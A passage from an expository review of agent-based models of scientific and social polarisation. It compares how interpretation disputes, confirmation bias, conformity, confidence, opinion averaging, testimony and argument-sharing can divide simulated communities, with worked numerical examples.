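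The two mechanisms could well operate together, and more recent models combine social influence with relations between beliefs. In *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*, Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues (2026) model agents who interact with others and also try to keep their own beliefs coherent. In *Coherent belief and opinion propagation produces more echo chambers* (2026), agents hold logically structured beliefs and identify like-minded neighbours by comparing both opinions and beliefs.

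### Telling the explanations apart

Factions could therefore come from a shared ideology, loyalty to a group, distrust of people with other beliefs, or background beliefs that affect how people read the evidence. We can see Freeborn's model as a precise version of the ideological explanation, since he suggests that the background beliefs could be worldviews. The explanations lead to different predictions about two observable things.

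| Explanation | Would the same bundles form if history ran again? | Would people divide if they saw the evidence without its source? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ideology | Yes | Yes |
| Related background beliefs | Yes, if people started with the same ones | Yes |
| Group loyalty | Not necessarily | Only if they knew their group's position |
| Distrust across questions | Not necessarily | No |

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, came close to rerunning history by randomly assigning American Democrats and Republicans to ten separate "worlds" and asking for their opinions on 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. Seeing this information widened the average gap between the parties from about 10 percentage points to 29 among people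 who identified strongly with their party, and from 8 to 21 among the rest.

Which side each party took was often arbitrary. For 13 of the statements, Democrats were the more favourable party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Which opinions went together also varied. The correlations between issues in one world explained, on average, only 3% of the variation in those correlations in another. The answers of the first ten people predicted the eventual party alignment much better than the answers of people who had seen no party information (a correlation of .67 against .18).

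This is good evidence that bundles can form without an ideology to hold them together. It is weaker evidence about long-standing disputes, because Macy and colleagues deliberately chose issues on which people had few existing opinions. Group loyalty also explains the result better than distrust of evidence does, since participants saw only which party agreed and had no evidence to assess. Marks and colleagues' experiment is similarly ambiguous, because someone who shares your political views probably also belongs to your political group.

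Comparing countries is a weaker version of the same test. Burattini Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *SimPol*, use the 2016 European Social Survey to study how differences between European belief systems might affect polarisation. If beliefs that go together in one country are unrelated in another, the content of the beliefs cannot be the whole explanation. But countries also differ in their parties, media and history, so the comparison would not show which other explanation was right.

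Survey correlations from a single country are even less informative, because all four explanations predict them. Modellers can also produce such correlations by assuming them. In *Ideological polarization in static networks*, Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) build a correlation between topics into their opinion model and use it to interpret American election surveys. This may describe the pattern well, but it doesn't explain why the topics are correlated.

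An experimenter could separate distrust from loyalty by varying an informant's beliefs and party independently. If Jill distrusts people because of their beliefs, she should discount a report from a member of her own party who disagrees with her about vaccines, and give more weight to one from an opponent who agrees with her. If she is loyal to her party, the informant's party should matter more to her than the informant's beliefs. The experimenter could then test for Freeborn's mechanism by showing the same results without any source, since his agents would still divide.

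The size of the mistaken group may also help distinguish group loyalty from distrust. *Bad polarization in structurally cohesive communities* (2025) describes agents who sample evidence selectively to hold whichever belief earns them the most support from like-minded neighbours. Agents whose beliefs the evidence doesn't support are consistently a minority, because a smaller group can offer each member more support. But under strong distrust, the mistaken share approaches half. A large, lasting mistaken group would therefore count against this version of group loyalty, while a small one would fit either explanation, since mild distrust also leaves only a minority mistaken.

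## Adding other causes of division

Agents can stay divided even if they never judge colleagues by their beliefs. They may interpret the same result differently, reject results that surprise them, act as their neighbours do, or follow whoever seems most confident. In bandit models, each of these tendencies can produce a lasting split under some conditions.

### Disagreeing about what a result shows

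Some critics of the Lyme trials accept the reported figures but deny that these figures settle how to treat patients. Michelini and colleagues (2023) model this kind of dispute. The scientists in their model share all their evidence and treat it as certain, but they assign it different Bayes factors.

The scientists want to know whether a hypothesis is true. Each experiment consists of several tests, each of which comes out positive or negative. The hypothesis is true, so half the tests come out positive. If it were false, the rate would be higher, for example 60%, and all the scientists know this figure. But each scientist makes their own assumption about the rate to expect if the hypothesis is true. The modellers draw these assumptions at random from a range centred on the correct value of 50%.

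Everyone starts with a credence of .5 in the hypothesis. Each round has four steps:

1. The community runs one experiment, and everyone sees the result.
2. Each scientist updates by Bayes' rule, using their own assumed rate.
3. Each scientist averages their assumed rate with those of colleagues who are close enough to them in both credence and assumed rate.
4. Anyone whose assumed rate has changed reassesses all the evidence so far.

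Half the tests come out positive, so Bayes' rule favours whichever of a scientist's two predictions is closer to .5. Scientists who assume a rate between .4 and .6 will therefore come to accept the hypothesis. A scientist who assumes .3 will find that the results fit a rate of .6 better than .3, and will become increasingly confident that the hypothesis is false.

Suppose Ann assumes a rate of .3, Bob .5 and Jill .7, and each listens only to people within .3 of them on both measures. The table shows their credences after a small experiment and after a large one.

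| Result | Ann | Bob | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 positives in 10 tests | .34 | .55 | .34 |
| 50 positives in 100 tests | .001 | .89 | .001 |

After the small experiment, Bob is close enough to talk to both of the others. Averaging leaves him at .5 and moves Ann to .4 and Jill to .6. Ann and Jill can now talk to each other too, so if the next experiment gives the same result, all three will settle on the correct rate of .5.

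After the large experiment, Bob's credence is too far from the others' for him to talk to them. Ann and Jill both reject the hypothesis, but their assumed rates are .4 apart, so they do not talk to each other either. Nobody's assumption changes, and further results only make each of them more certain.

More evidence made matters worse here because it drove the scientists apart before they had discussed how to interpret it. Michelini and colleagues found the same pattern in 500 simulations of each combination of settings. Larger experiments made correct consensus less common when starting assumptions varied widely and scientists talked only to others whose assumed rates were within about .2 to .4 of their own. Most of the decline occurred as experiments grew from 5 tests to 25.

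Outside that range, the size of the experiments mattered much less. Scientists whose tolerance was below the range rarely influenced anyone who disagreed with them, whatever the evidence. If Ann and Jill's tolerance had been above it, they would have talked to each other after the large experiment and reached the correct rate by averaging their estimates. Averaging works here only because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the model. If a whole field shared a mistaken assumption, averaging would not correct it.

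Across all the settings the modellers tried, 78% of simulations ended in correct consensus. False consensus was rare in nearly every setting, so most failures were splits. A split lasts when nobody with a good assumption is close enough to influence the people with bad ones. The modellers suggest that scientists who disagree should talk more about how to interpret their data. They do not recommend smaller studies, which slow a community down and can occasionally make false consensus more likely.

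The agents are oddly unable to learn from their own failed predictions. If 500 of 1,000 tests come out positive, Ann should notice that neither a 30% nor a 60% rate fits. At a true rate of 60%, the chance of 500 or fewer positives is less than one in a billion. The model is therefore more convincing for disputes over an assumption that the data cannot easily test, such as whether the participants in a Lyme trial were similar enough to the patients doctors usually see.

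### Rejecting surprising results

In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) represent confirmation bias by having agents tend to reject results that seem improbable given what they already believe. Agents choose between action A, which succeeds 49.9% of the time, and action B, which succeeds 50% of the time. As in Zollman's 2010 model, they keep running counts for each action. Each round, they test the action they prefer 1,000 times.

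When a colleague reports a result, the agent uses these counts to work out how probable exactly that result was. If this probability is p, then:

chance of accepting the report = pᵗ

The number t measures how intolerant the agents are. When t is 0, they accept everything. If p is .1, an agent accepts the report 56% of the time when t is .25, 32% of the time when t is .5, and 18% of the time when t is .75. Agents always accept their own results.

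Gabriel and O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and found that groups reached the truth more often as t increased. Like Zollman's stubborn agents, biased agents who prefer B are slower to abandon it after a run of bad results, so the bias is another source of transient diversity.

The bias has this benefit, but it also slows agreement. In a later version of the model, described in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026), every group without the bias agreed within 10,000 rounds, but when t was .75, a few groups had still not agreed after 30,000. The bias also helps little when the problem is easier. If A's success rate is .475 instead of .499, nearly every group finds the better action without it.

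Some of the benefit probably comes from agents ignoring evidence whether or not it agrees with their beliefs. With 1,000 tests, any exact number of successes is improbable. Suppose an agent has seen 500 successes and 500 failures with B. The most probable report from a colleague is another 500 successes, but the agent gives it a chance of only about 1.8%. Even when t is .25, the agent accepts this report just 37% of the time. It accepts a much more surprising report of 450 successes about 20% of the time. These agents therefore reject most of the evidence that agrees with them too, which has much the same effect as removing links from the network.

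This explanation fits Gabriel and O'Connor's finding in the chapter that the bias helped less when agents ran only 10 tests per round, even though the problem was harder. With so few tests, each possible result is more probable, so agents reject fewer results.

In another version of the model, agents consider only which action a result supports, and are more likely to accept a result if it supports the action they already think is better. This is closer to the usual meaning of confirmation bias. More bias again led to better group decisions, so the benefit does not depend entirely on how improbable exact results are.

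None of these groups stays divided forever, because even a very surprising report has some chance of acceptance. Gabriel and O'Connor removed that chance by having agents reject every result whose probability fell below a fixed cutoff. Sceptics could then dismiss all the results that would have corrected them, and some groups split permanently. In groups of six, polarisation became more common as the cutoff rose, until it happened in almost every run. A high cutoff also left fewer agents with true beliefs.

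As with distrust, a split is permanent only if the evidence loses all its influence on the sceptics. Gabriel and O'Connor note that if they had stopped their simulations at an arbitrary point, the two versions would have looked more alike.

### Acting as one's neighbours do

In the models so far, agents always take the action they believe is better. People do not always do this when their colleagues are watching. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* gives the example of Charles Maitland, physician to the English aristocrat Lady Mary Wortley Montagu. In the early 1700s she promoted variolation, which protected people against smallpox by putting pus from an infection into a small scratch. Maitland knew it worked, but he hesitated to perform it in front of other British physicians.

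Weatherall and O'Connor's agents update on all the evidence they receive, exactly as in the basic model. Only their choice of action changes:

appeal of A = estimated success rate of A + k × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B)

The appeal of B follows the same formula with the letters swapped. The constant k sets how much the agents care about conforming. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that an agent will use B only if B's estimated advantage is greater than 2k times the majority for A among the agent's neighbours.

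Suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 55%. An agent on a complete network of ten knows both rates, but all nine neighbours use A. The agent will try B only if B's advantage of .05 is greater than 18k, so k must be below about .0028. If k is .1, B's advantage is outweighed when even one more neighbour uses A than B.

Weatherall and O'Connor used these success rates in about 10,000 simulations per setting, run on random networks of ten agents. The table shows how often all ten agents ended up using the same action.

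| k | All use B | All use A | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| .0005 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| .1 | 55% | 44% | 1% |

At the highest of these values, the outcome is close to a coin toss. The agents settle on whichever action happens to become popular first. When k was .5, groups with three, four and five actions to choose from found the best one 34%, 25% and 19% of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. Without conformity, groups with five actions found the best one more than 88% of the time.

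Uniform behaviour can also hide disagreement. When k was .1, all the agents acted alike in 99% of simulations, but their beliefs agreed in only about 16%. Where they acted alike but disagreed, some agents privately preferred the action that nobody was taking. They never tested it, so nobody gathered the evidence that could have changed their colleagues' minds.

Splits were rare in these simulations because they require tightly connected groups with few links between them. In clumpy networks, which have only one link between two such groups, between 25% and 50% of simulations ended in polarisation once k was large enough. Suppose each group has five members, and one group uses A while the other uses B. The A user who is linked to the other group has four neighbours using A and one using B, so they will switch only if B's estimated advantage is greater than 6k. If the true advantage is .05,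 any k above about .008 will prevent the switch, however much evidence comes across the link.

Unlike in the basic model, this agent learns that B is better but keeps using A, so the other four never see any results from B. The split lasts as long as the pressure inside the group outweighs B's advantage.

The cycle does not allow such splits. An agent on the border between A users and B users has one neighbour of each kind, so the social pressures cancel and the agent chooses based on the evidence. When k was .1, agents on a cycle ended up using the better action 87% of the time, compared with 57% on a wheel.

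The effect weakens if agents sometimes ignore their neighbours and act on their own beliefs. Doing this occasionally makes hardly any difference, but accurate beliefs become increasingly common as agents do it more often. The effect also weakens if B's advantage is larger, because agents then lose more by conforming while the pressure to conform stays the same. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this helps explain why smallpox variolation spread while handwashing did not. When the physician Ignaz Semmelweis made student doctors in Vienna wash their hands in 1847, deaths among their maternity patients fell sharply, but his colleagues rejected the practice. Unlike people facing a smallpox outbreak, they were not in danger themselves.

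The paper acknowledges that conformity is only one possible explanation of the Semmelweis case. His colleagues may have found his theory implausible or distrusted him as a source. The model shows that conformity could have led them to reject the theory, but establishing that it did would require historical evidence that some of them privately thought he was right.

### Following confident people

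Weatherall and O'Connor's agents give every neighbour equal weight, but people may be more willing to follow someone who seems sure. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) study what happens when agents' influence depends on their confidence.

The agents choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the rewards. Before choosing, an agent accumulates noisy impressions until one option is far enough ahead, a process psychologists call drift-diffusion. Agents are more confident when they see a bigger difference between the options and when they decide faster. Confidence therefore reflects how strongly an agent favours an option, whether or not that option is the right one. In one set of simulations, wrong choices in the first half of a run had an average confidence of .73, compared with .98 for correct ones.

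Before each choice, agents adjust their own estimate of an option's value according to what their neighbours did last time:

value used = own estimate + λ × confidence-weighted share of neighbours who chose it

The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of social influence. Agents also learn from their neighbours' rewards after each choice, and learn faster from confident neighbours. The agents are split evenly between two communities, and Γ (gamma) is the share of social influence that comes from the other community.

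With the default settings, when agents are nearly indifferent, a small early lead for either option grows if λ is above 2/3 and shrinks if it is below. If one option has a confidence-weighted lead of x, this adds λx to the difference in value that each agent sees. Agents then choose the leading option more often, and its share exceeds the other's by 6λx. Nearly indifferent agents have a confidence of about .25, so the new lead is a quarter of that gap, or 1.5λx, which is larger than x when λ is above 2/3.

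If the two communities lean in opposite directions, the difference between them is multiplied by 1.5λ(1 − 2Γ) instead. When λ is .9, a lead that both communities share grows by 35% per round. If Γ is .3, a difference between the communities shrinks by almost half each round, so they tend to move together. If Γ is .02, the difference grows by about 30% each round, and the communities can drift towards opposite options. The calculation applies only to small early leads, so Bontemps and Banerjee used simulations to find where communities end up.

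The table shows three examples with 400 agents and 300 rounds. The loss is the total expected reward that agents missed by choosing the worse option.

| Outcome | λ | Γ | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus | .4 | .3 | 450 | 24,000 |
| Split | .9 | .02 | 5,998 | 12,000 |
| False consensus | .9 | .3 | 11,988 | 12,000 |

Each outcome occurred in all 300 simulations of its example. Bontemps and Banerjee chose the settings to illustrate the three outcomes, so the results don't show how common each one is. The better option also had a larger advantage in the first example, which is why the largest possible loss is higher there.

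Shared error was twice as harmful as disagreement because all the agents were wrong instead of half. Weak links can therefore protect one community from another's mistake, but they also prevent the community that is right from correcting the one that is wrong.

The split is hard to undo because the social pull is so large. Once agents become almost fully confident, their own community's choices add about .86 to the apparent value of the option it favours, while the better option's reward is only .1 higher. An agent whose community favours the worse option would therefore keep choosing it even after estimating both rewards correctly, as in the conformity model. The general pattern of outcomes was the same in runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

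Moderate influence (λ between about .27 and .53) helped. In the example that ended in correct consensus, the same agents would have lost about 7,400 if they had learned alone. Across a wider grid of settings, false consensus was the most common outcome in 51% of combinations and polarisation in 9%. These shares depend on the range chosen, which included values of λ as high as 1.6.

At one setting in Bontemps and Banerjee's model, copying neighbours' choices was the main cause of false consensus, and confidence made it somewhat worse. False consensus occurred in 83% of simulations with the full model. Bontemps and Banerjee then removed the model's components one at a time. The figure fell only to 73% when neighbours' confidence no longer affected their influence. It fell to zero when agents stopped taking neighbours' choices into account at all, although no group reached correct consensus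 in the available time either.

Confidence also protected against false consensus. In this model, confident agents learn more from disappointing results than unconfident ones do, which helps them abandon a mistake. When Bontemps and Banerjee removed this feature, false consensus rose to 99%. The protection depends on their assumption about how confident people learn, whereas agents with a strong confirmation bias would learn less from disappointing results.

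### How the causes would show up in data

All four causes can leave a community in two camps, so researchers cannot tell which one produced the division by surveying final opinions. They would need to observe how people respond to particular results, and to record what people believe separately from what they do.

Researchers could ask doctors before a trial what they would conclude from each possible outcome. If the two camps give different answers, they disagree about what the evidence means. If they agree in advance, but one camp criticises the trial after an unwelcome result, confirmation bias is more likely. If the criticism depends on who ran the trial, the problem is probably distrust. The easiest way to detect conformity would be to compare what doctors prescribe with what they say anonymously.

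Bontemps and Banerjee propose experiments that vary a person's confidence while keeping their accuracy the same. They predict that other people will follow the more confident person, and that an early mistake will last longer if someone makes it confidently. They also expect people to be less influenced by someone who takes longer to decide.

| Cause | Expected trace in data | Evidence against it |
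|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations | Camps accept the same figures but disagree, even in advance, about what they would show | Camps agree in advance on what each result would mean |
| Confirmation bias | People reject surprising results, whoever reports them | People judge a study's methods the same way whatever it finds |
| Conformity | People privately favour one action but take the one their colleagues take, and few test the unpopular action | People act on their own beliefs even when their colleagues do otherwise |
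| Confidence | People follow confident colleagues more than equally accurate but hesitant ones | Influence depends on accuracy alone |

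## Choosing what agents pass on: results, opinions or arguments

Agents in the bandit models report results, so their colleagues can assess the evidence for themselves. People often pass on other things, such as an opinion, a yes-or-no verdict or the argument they find most convincing. The modeller's choice of what agents pass on can determine whether the community agrees.

Suppose two undecided doctors each read a study that multiplies their odds that a treatment works by 4, raising their credence from .5 to .8. The table shows how their credence after one conversation depends on what they exchange.

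| What they exchange | If they read different studies | If they read the same study |
|---|---|---|
| The studies themselves | .94 | .80 |
| Their credences, which they average | .80 | .80 |
| A verdict ("it works") that each thinks is 75% likely to be right | .92 | .92 |

Only doctors who exchange the studies get the right answer both when they have read separate studies and when they have read the same one. Doctors who average their opinions don't become more confident after reading separate studies, even though two studies are stronger evidence than one, because their opinions already agree. Doctors who exchange verdicts triple the odds whatever evidence a verdict is based on, so they count the study twice if they have read the same one. If they repeat their verdicts the next day, they will become more confident again without any new evidence.

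### Averaging opinions

The best-known averaging model comes from Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (2002). Each agent's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and in every round all the agents revise their opinions at once:

new opinion = average of all opinions within ε of the agent's own

The average includes the agent's own opinion. Here ε (epsilon) has a new meaning. It is the "bound of confidence", which sets how much disagreement agents tolerate. Suppose ε is .22 and five agents start at .1, .3, .5, .7 and .9. At first they listen only to the nearest agent on either side. The outer agents move inwards, and after six rounds all five are at .5. Without the moderate at .5, the lower two would settle at .2 and the upper two at .8, and the pairs would ignore each other forever.

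Nothing in this model can show either pair that it is wrong. In *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour* (2006), Hegselmann and Krause therefore added a pull towards a true opinion:

new opinion = α × truth + (1 − α) × average of all opinions within ε

α (alpha) is how strongly an agent's opinion is pulled toward the truth, and it can differ between agents. If α is above 0 for every agent, they all eventually reach the truth. Hegselmann and Krause call this result the Funnel theorem.

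The reason is easiest to see when α is the same for everyone. Let D be the distance between the truth and the agent furthest from it. An average of opinions can't be further from the truth than D, and the pull towards the truth then removes a share α of the remaining distance. After each round, therefore, nobody is further from the truth than (1 − α) × D. The largest distance at least halves every 14 rounds if α is .05, and every 69 rounds if α is .01.

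Suppose the truth is .8 in the example with four agents. If the truth doesn't attract the lower pair, they stay at .2. If α is .05 for everyone, the lower pair drift upwards and start listening to the upper pair after about 20 rounds.

In Hegselmann and Krause's model, the pull towards the truth represents evidence, but it acts on agents whatever they believe. A permanent sceptic in O'Connor and Weatherall's model is like an agent whose α, the strength of that pull, is 0. O'Connor and Weatherall explain how agents become permanent sceptics, whereas Hegselmann and Krause have to assume that some agents have an α of 0.

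### Stating verdicts

Laputa, a simulation by Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson, represents testimony. Its agents tell each other whether they think a claim is true, but not why or exactly how confident they are. Each round has four steps:

1. Some agents consult an outside source of their own, which is not always right.
2. Agents who are confident enough tell their neighbours that the claim is true, or that it is false. The others stay silent.
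3. Agents revise their credence in the claim.
4. Agents revise their trust in each source they heard from.

The appendix to *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, 2018) sets out the formulas. In terms of odds, an agent who hears that the claim is true updates like this:

new odds = old odds × t / (1 − t)

An agent's trust, t, is how likely they think the source is to be right. A report that the claim is true multiplies the agent's odds on the claim by t/(1 − t), and a report that it is false divides them by the same factor. If t is .75, a report that the claim is true triples the odds. If t is .5, it changes nothing. If t is .25, it divides the odds by three, which is anti-updating. That is sensible if the source really is wrong three times out of four.

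An agent trusts a source more when it says what the agent already thought likely, and less when it says the opposite. Suppose Ann has a credence of .8 in a claim and Bob has a credence of .2. Both think a source is equally likely to be right 80% or 40% of the time, so their trust in it starts at .6. The source then keeps telling them the claim is true.

| Reports so far | Ann's credence | Bob's credence | Bob's trust |
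|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .80 | .20 | .60 |
| 1 | .86 | .27 | .55 |
| 3 | .96 | .32 | .49 |
| 5 | above .99 | .28 | .45 |
| 10 | above .99 | .08 | .40 |

At first Bob becomes more confident in the claim, but each report also lowers his trust in the source. After three reports he thinks the source is more likely to be wrong than right, so another report that the claim is true makes him more confident that it is false.

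In 2013 Olsson simulated groups whose agents talked to each other but consulted no outside sources. When agents trusted each other and leaned very slightly towards a claim, almost all were certain of it within ten rounds. Groups polarised when agents trusted people who gave false reports or distrusted people who told the truth.

Pallavicini and colleagues found polarisation to be far more common. They simulated groups of 50 whose members started out undecided, leaning towards the truth or already divided, and varied how much agents trusted each other and their own outside sources. All 285 kinds of group polarised to some degree, and most polarised as far as possible, splitting into two equal camps in which everyone was certain.

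The researchers then looked for the cause by changing one feature at a time. Groups still polarised when the density of the network changed, and when agents had to consult their outside source before repeating a verdict. Groups also polarised, though more slowly, when trust stayed fixed, but this test used a smaller set of runs whose data the researchers collected by hand.

### Are the polarised agents rational?

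Polarisation on this scale seemed irrational to Pallavicini and colleagues, so they concluded that the model leaves something out. The alternative was to accept that these groups polarise rationally, on the view that Bayesian updating is what makes someone rational. They proposed that the agents lack a response to higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has reasoned or investigated. When an equally careful colleague disagrees with you, you have some reason to doubt yourself, but a Laputa agent loses trust in the colleague and not in its own ability to investigate.

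Olsson replied in *Why Bayesian agents polarize* that this cannot be the cause, because groups in Laputa can polarise even when nobody consults an outside source, and agents then have no investigations of their own to doubt. His reply succeeds against the proposal as Pallavicini and colleagues stated it, but they did not specify an exact rule. A rule that made agents less confident in the claim itself, as well as in their investigations, might still reduce polarisation.

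Olsson's own explanation is that agents judge a source by whether it says what they expected, and that they allow for it being systematically wrong. He illustrates this with John and Mary, whose credences in a true claim are .25 and .75. Both think the source is no better than a coin toss on average, but allow that it may be somewhat better or worse. The source repeatedly says that the claim is true, and after 20 rounds John is almost certain that it is false, while Mary is almost certain that it is true.

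However, this example depends on a shortcut in Laputa. Before each report, the agents treat the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source as independent, which Pallavicini and colleagues describe as a mathematical convenience. But a report makes the two dependent. Once a source has said that the claim is true, the claim is more likely to be true if the source is reliable than if it is not. A full Bayesian would keep this dependence when updating on the next report, but Laputa's agents drop it.

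If Bob in the earlier example had kept track of the connection, his credence after ten reports would have been .82 instead of .08. The reports would have multiplied his odds by a factor that depended only on his initial trust in the source, which was the same as Ann's. Two full Bayesians who start with the same trust in a source therefore always move in the same direction. John and Mary would not move at all, because reports from a source that is as likely to be biased against the truth as towards it are no evidence for or against the claim.

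Full Bayesians can still polarise if they start with different levels of trust. In another of Olsson's examples, John thinks the source is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and Mary thinks the reverse, so the same report rightly moves their beliefs apart. Olsson is therefore right that Bayesians can polarise, but Laputa is poor evidence that they do so as easily as Pallavicini and colleagues found.

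Olsson also argues that polarisation can be rational in another sense, because it sometimes brings a group closer to the truth on average. If John starts at .1 and Mary at .75, they end up near 0 and 1, and their average credence in the true claim rises from .425 to .5. But whether the group gets closer to the truth depends on how one measures accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares each person's distance from the truth. By that measure their average error rises from .44 to .5, because John's move from .1 to 0 adds more error than Mary's move from .75 to 1 removes.

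### Passing on arguments

Someone who hears only an opinion can't tell what it is based on, or whether two people who agree have separate reasons. Hahn (2023) argues in *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* that polarisation seems surprising partly because researchers have overlooked how sources depend on one another. Even if two people have the same evidence from the world and the same number of neighbours, one can end up with more accurate beliefs because of their position in the network.

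One way to deal with this is to have agents pass on individual arguments that others can recognise. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) introduces a set of models, called NormAN, that work this way. The agents might be considering whether a patient has lung cancer, and the arguments might be that the patient smokes or has a clear X-ray. Agents update by Bayes' rule when they hear a new argument and ignore any they have already heard, so nobody counts the same evidence twice. Everyone starts with the same credence and interprets each argument in the same way, so agents disagree only if they have heard different arguments.

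The modeller also has to decide which argument agents pass on. They can choose one at random, favour the one they heard most recently, or choose the one with the most impact in favour of their current view:

impact = credence after hearing only this argument − starting credence

Agents who favour the hypothesis share the argument with the largest positive impact, and those who doubt it share the one with the largest negative impact.

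Suppose Ann and Bob each start with a credence of .5, and there are four arguments, which multiply the odds by 9, 3, 1/3 and 1/9. Ann knows the arguments that multiply by 9 and 1/3, so her odds are 3 and her credence is .75. Bob knows the other two, so his credence is .25. They simultaneously tell each other the strongest argument for their own view. Ann's credence falls to .25 and Bob's rises to .75, so they have swapped sides. Each now gives the strongest argument for their new view, but the other already knows it, so nothing more changes. If they had shared all four arguments, both would have ended up at .5.

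Assaad and Hahn (2024), in *Rational Polarization: Sharing Only One's Best Evidence Can Lead to Group Polarization*, tested the three rules on groups of 50. Ten randomly chosen agents each received one of ten arguments, and the others could learn arguments only from their neighbours. When agents shared arguments at random or favoured recent ones, every connected group reached agreement, however sparse the network, because all the arguments eventually reached everyone.

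When agents shared only their most impactful argument, their beliefs did not converge. Credences covered the widest range, about .9, on a cycle when the arguments on the two sides were equally strong. Sparse networks widened the spread because an argument had fewer routes to each agent, and a neighbour who saw no reason to share it could block a route. When each agent had 48 neighbours and the evidence strongly favoured one side, the range was only about .09. Credences ended up scattered between the extremes, which Assaad and Hahn consider more realistic than Laputa's two camps of completely certain agents.

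NormAN can also reproduce group polarisation, in which a group that leans one way leans further after a discussion. Agents who only average their opinions cannot polarise this way, because an average is never more extreme than the opinions that go into it. But arguments can add up, and if a group already leans one way, the arguments its members have not yet shared will probably favour that side too. Assaad and colleagues found this shift in most of their simulations.

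Assaad and Hahn argue that these agents are more rational than those in earlier Bayesian models of polarisation, because they never discount evidence or lie. Sharing only one's best argument is also a reasonable way to save time. Assaad and Hahn acknowledge that if rational people must share everything they know, the model does not show that polarisation can be rational.

There are two further reasons for doubt. The agents are strangely inflexible, since most people would move on to their second-best argument if the listener already knew their best one. If Ann and Bob did so after swapping sides, both would reach .5. The agents also take each argument at face value. A listener who knew that a neighbour shared only the strongest argument for their own view would suspect that there were arguments on the other side and be harder to persuade.

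### Comparing the types on the same evidence

These models differ in many ways besides communication, which makes it hard to tell what causes their different results. Assaad dealt with this by giving the same test results to four copies of a group of ten agents over 100 rounds. The copies differed only in how agents used information from others. The hypothesis was true, and more than half the tests came out positive on average.

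| Group | How agents form their credence |
|---|---|
| Silent | From their own results |
| Sharing results | From their own results and their neighbours' |
| Averaging | Half from their own results, half from their neighbours' average credence |
| Testimony | From their own results, counting each neighbour's verdict as another result |

When agents interpreted results correctly, averaging was more accurate than staying silent but less accurate than sharing results. Testimony was the least accurate method and the only one that led whole groups to agree on the wrong answer.

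This happens because verdicts can outweigh evidence. Suppose ten agents have eight neighbours each, and 60% of tests come out positive. The chance that six or more agents get a negative result in the first round is about 17%. If that happens, exchanging verdicts leaves all ten thinking that the hypothesis is probably false. Each agent then receives eight negative verdicts per round but runs only one test. Even if that test is positive, the agent's odds that the hypothesis is true fall by a factor of about 17.

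Assaad also simulated agents who misjudge the strength of the evidence. Each agent multiplied every likelihood ratio by a personal factor between about .90 and 1.11. When at most about 60% of tests were positive, these agents did worse by sharing results than by staying silent, and did best by averaging.

These small errors accumulate. If 55% of tests are positive, the roughly 40% of agents whose factor is below about .98 will eventually reject the true hypothesis. Sharing results gives them more evidence to misread, so they reject it sooner. Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out, as in Michelini and colleagues' model.

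No type of communication was best in every condition, so a modeller who recommends more or less communication needs to explain why the type they chose fits the people in question. For example, doctors who read each other's trial data resemble the agents who share results, while patients who tell each other online that a treatment worked are closer to the agents who share testimony.

### Sharing freely with like-minded people

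Sharing evidence can leave a community divided if people share it mainly with those who already agree with them. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, modelled 100 agents trying to find which of two answers is true. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence and knows the probability that this evidence is right, which averages 59%. About 41% of agents therefore start by favouring the wrong answer.

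The agents meet in pairs, and homophily makes them more likely to meet people with similar credences:

chance of meeting someone ∝ (1 − difference in credence)ʰ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and h sets the strength of homophily. Suppose an agent has a credence of .9. When h is 0, they are equally likely to meet someone at .2 and someone at .8. When h is 1, they are three times as likely to meet the person at .8, and when h is 10, about 59,000 times as likely.

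The agent then receives up to k pieces of evidence from the other agent, who chooses the best evidence for each answer in proportion to their own credence in it. If k is 10, an agent with a credence of .9 in one answer passes on nine pieces of evidence for it and one against it.

When k was high, everyone reached the truth if there was no homophily, but the population split into two confident camps if homophily was strong. When k was low, the population did moderately well at any level of homophily. Stein and colleagues estimated that, at average homophily, sharing more evidence helped agents who started out wrong, but not when homophily was roughly one standard deviation higher.

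When k is high, like-minded agents can become confident before they have met many agents on the other side, and their confidence then makes such meetings even rarer. A low k keeps credences moderate for longer, so the two sides go on meeting. The outcome in O'Connor and Weatherall's model similarly depends on whether persuasion outpaces growing certainty.

The pattern also appeared when agents shared with many others at once and when they shared only evidence for their own view. It was weaker when the initial evidence was better. Even in the worst conditions, exchanging evidence usually left the population closer to the truth than it started. The results are therefore a reason to worry about heavy sharing within like-minded groups, but not about heavy sharing in general.

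Stein and colleagues describe their agents as processing information perfectly. The agents do process each piece of evidence they receive perfectly, but like NormAN's agents, they do not consider what the sender left out. A perfect reasoner who heard nine arguments for a view from someone who already held it would take into account how that person had chosen them.

### Sharing predictions or support for a theory

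Scientists can also tell each other what a theory predicts without saying whether they accept it. The difference matters in Hallgren and colleagues' simulation of the phlogiston and oxygen theories, where the gas observers and the mass observers agreed only when they shared their support for each theory as well as their predictions. An agent's support changes as follows:

new support = (1 − α) × own support + α × neighbours' average support + prediction score

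Support is on a logarithmic scale. The prediction score rises with the probability that the theory gave to the agent's latest observation. α is the weight each agent gives to other agents' support. When α is 0, agents keep their support private, but they can still share predictions by combining their probability distributions for the quantities in each theory.

The gas observers had little reason to prefer phlogiston, since both theories predicted the same average amount of gas. They probably came to favour it because its prediction was slightly more precise, and this advantage added up over many rounds. The mass observers had much stronger evidence for oxygen, but they conveyed its strength only when they shared support rather than predictions.

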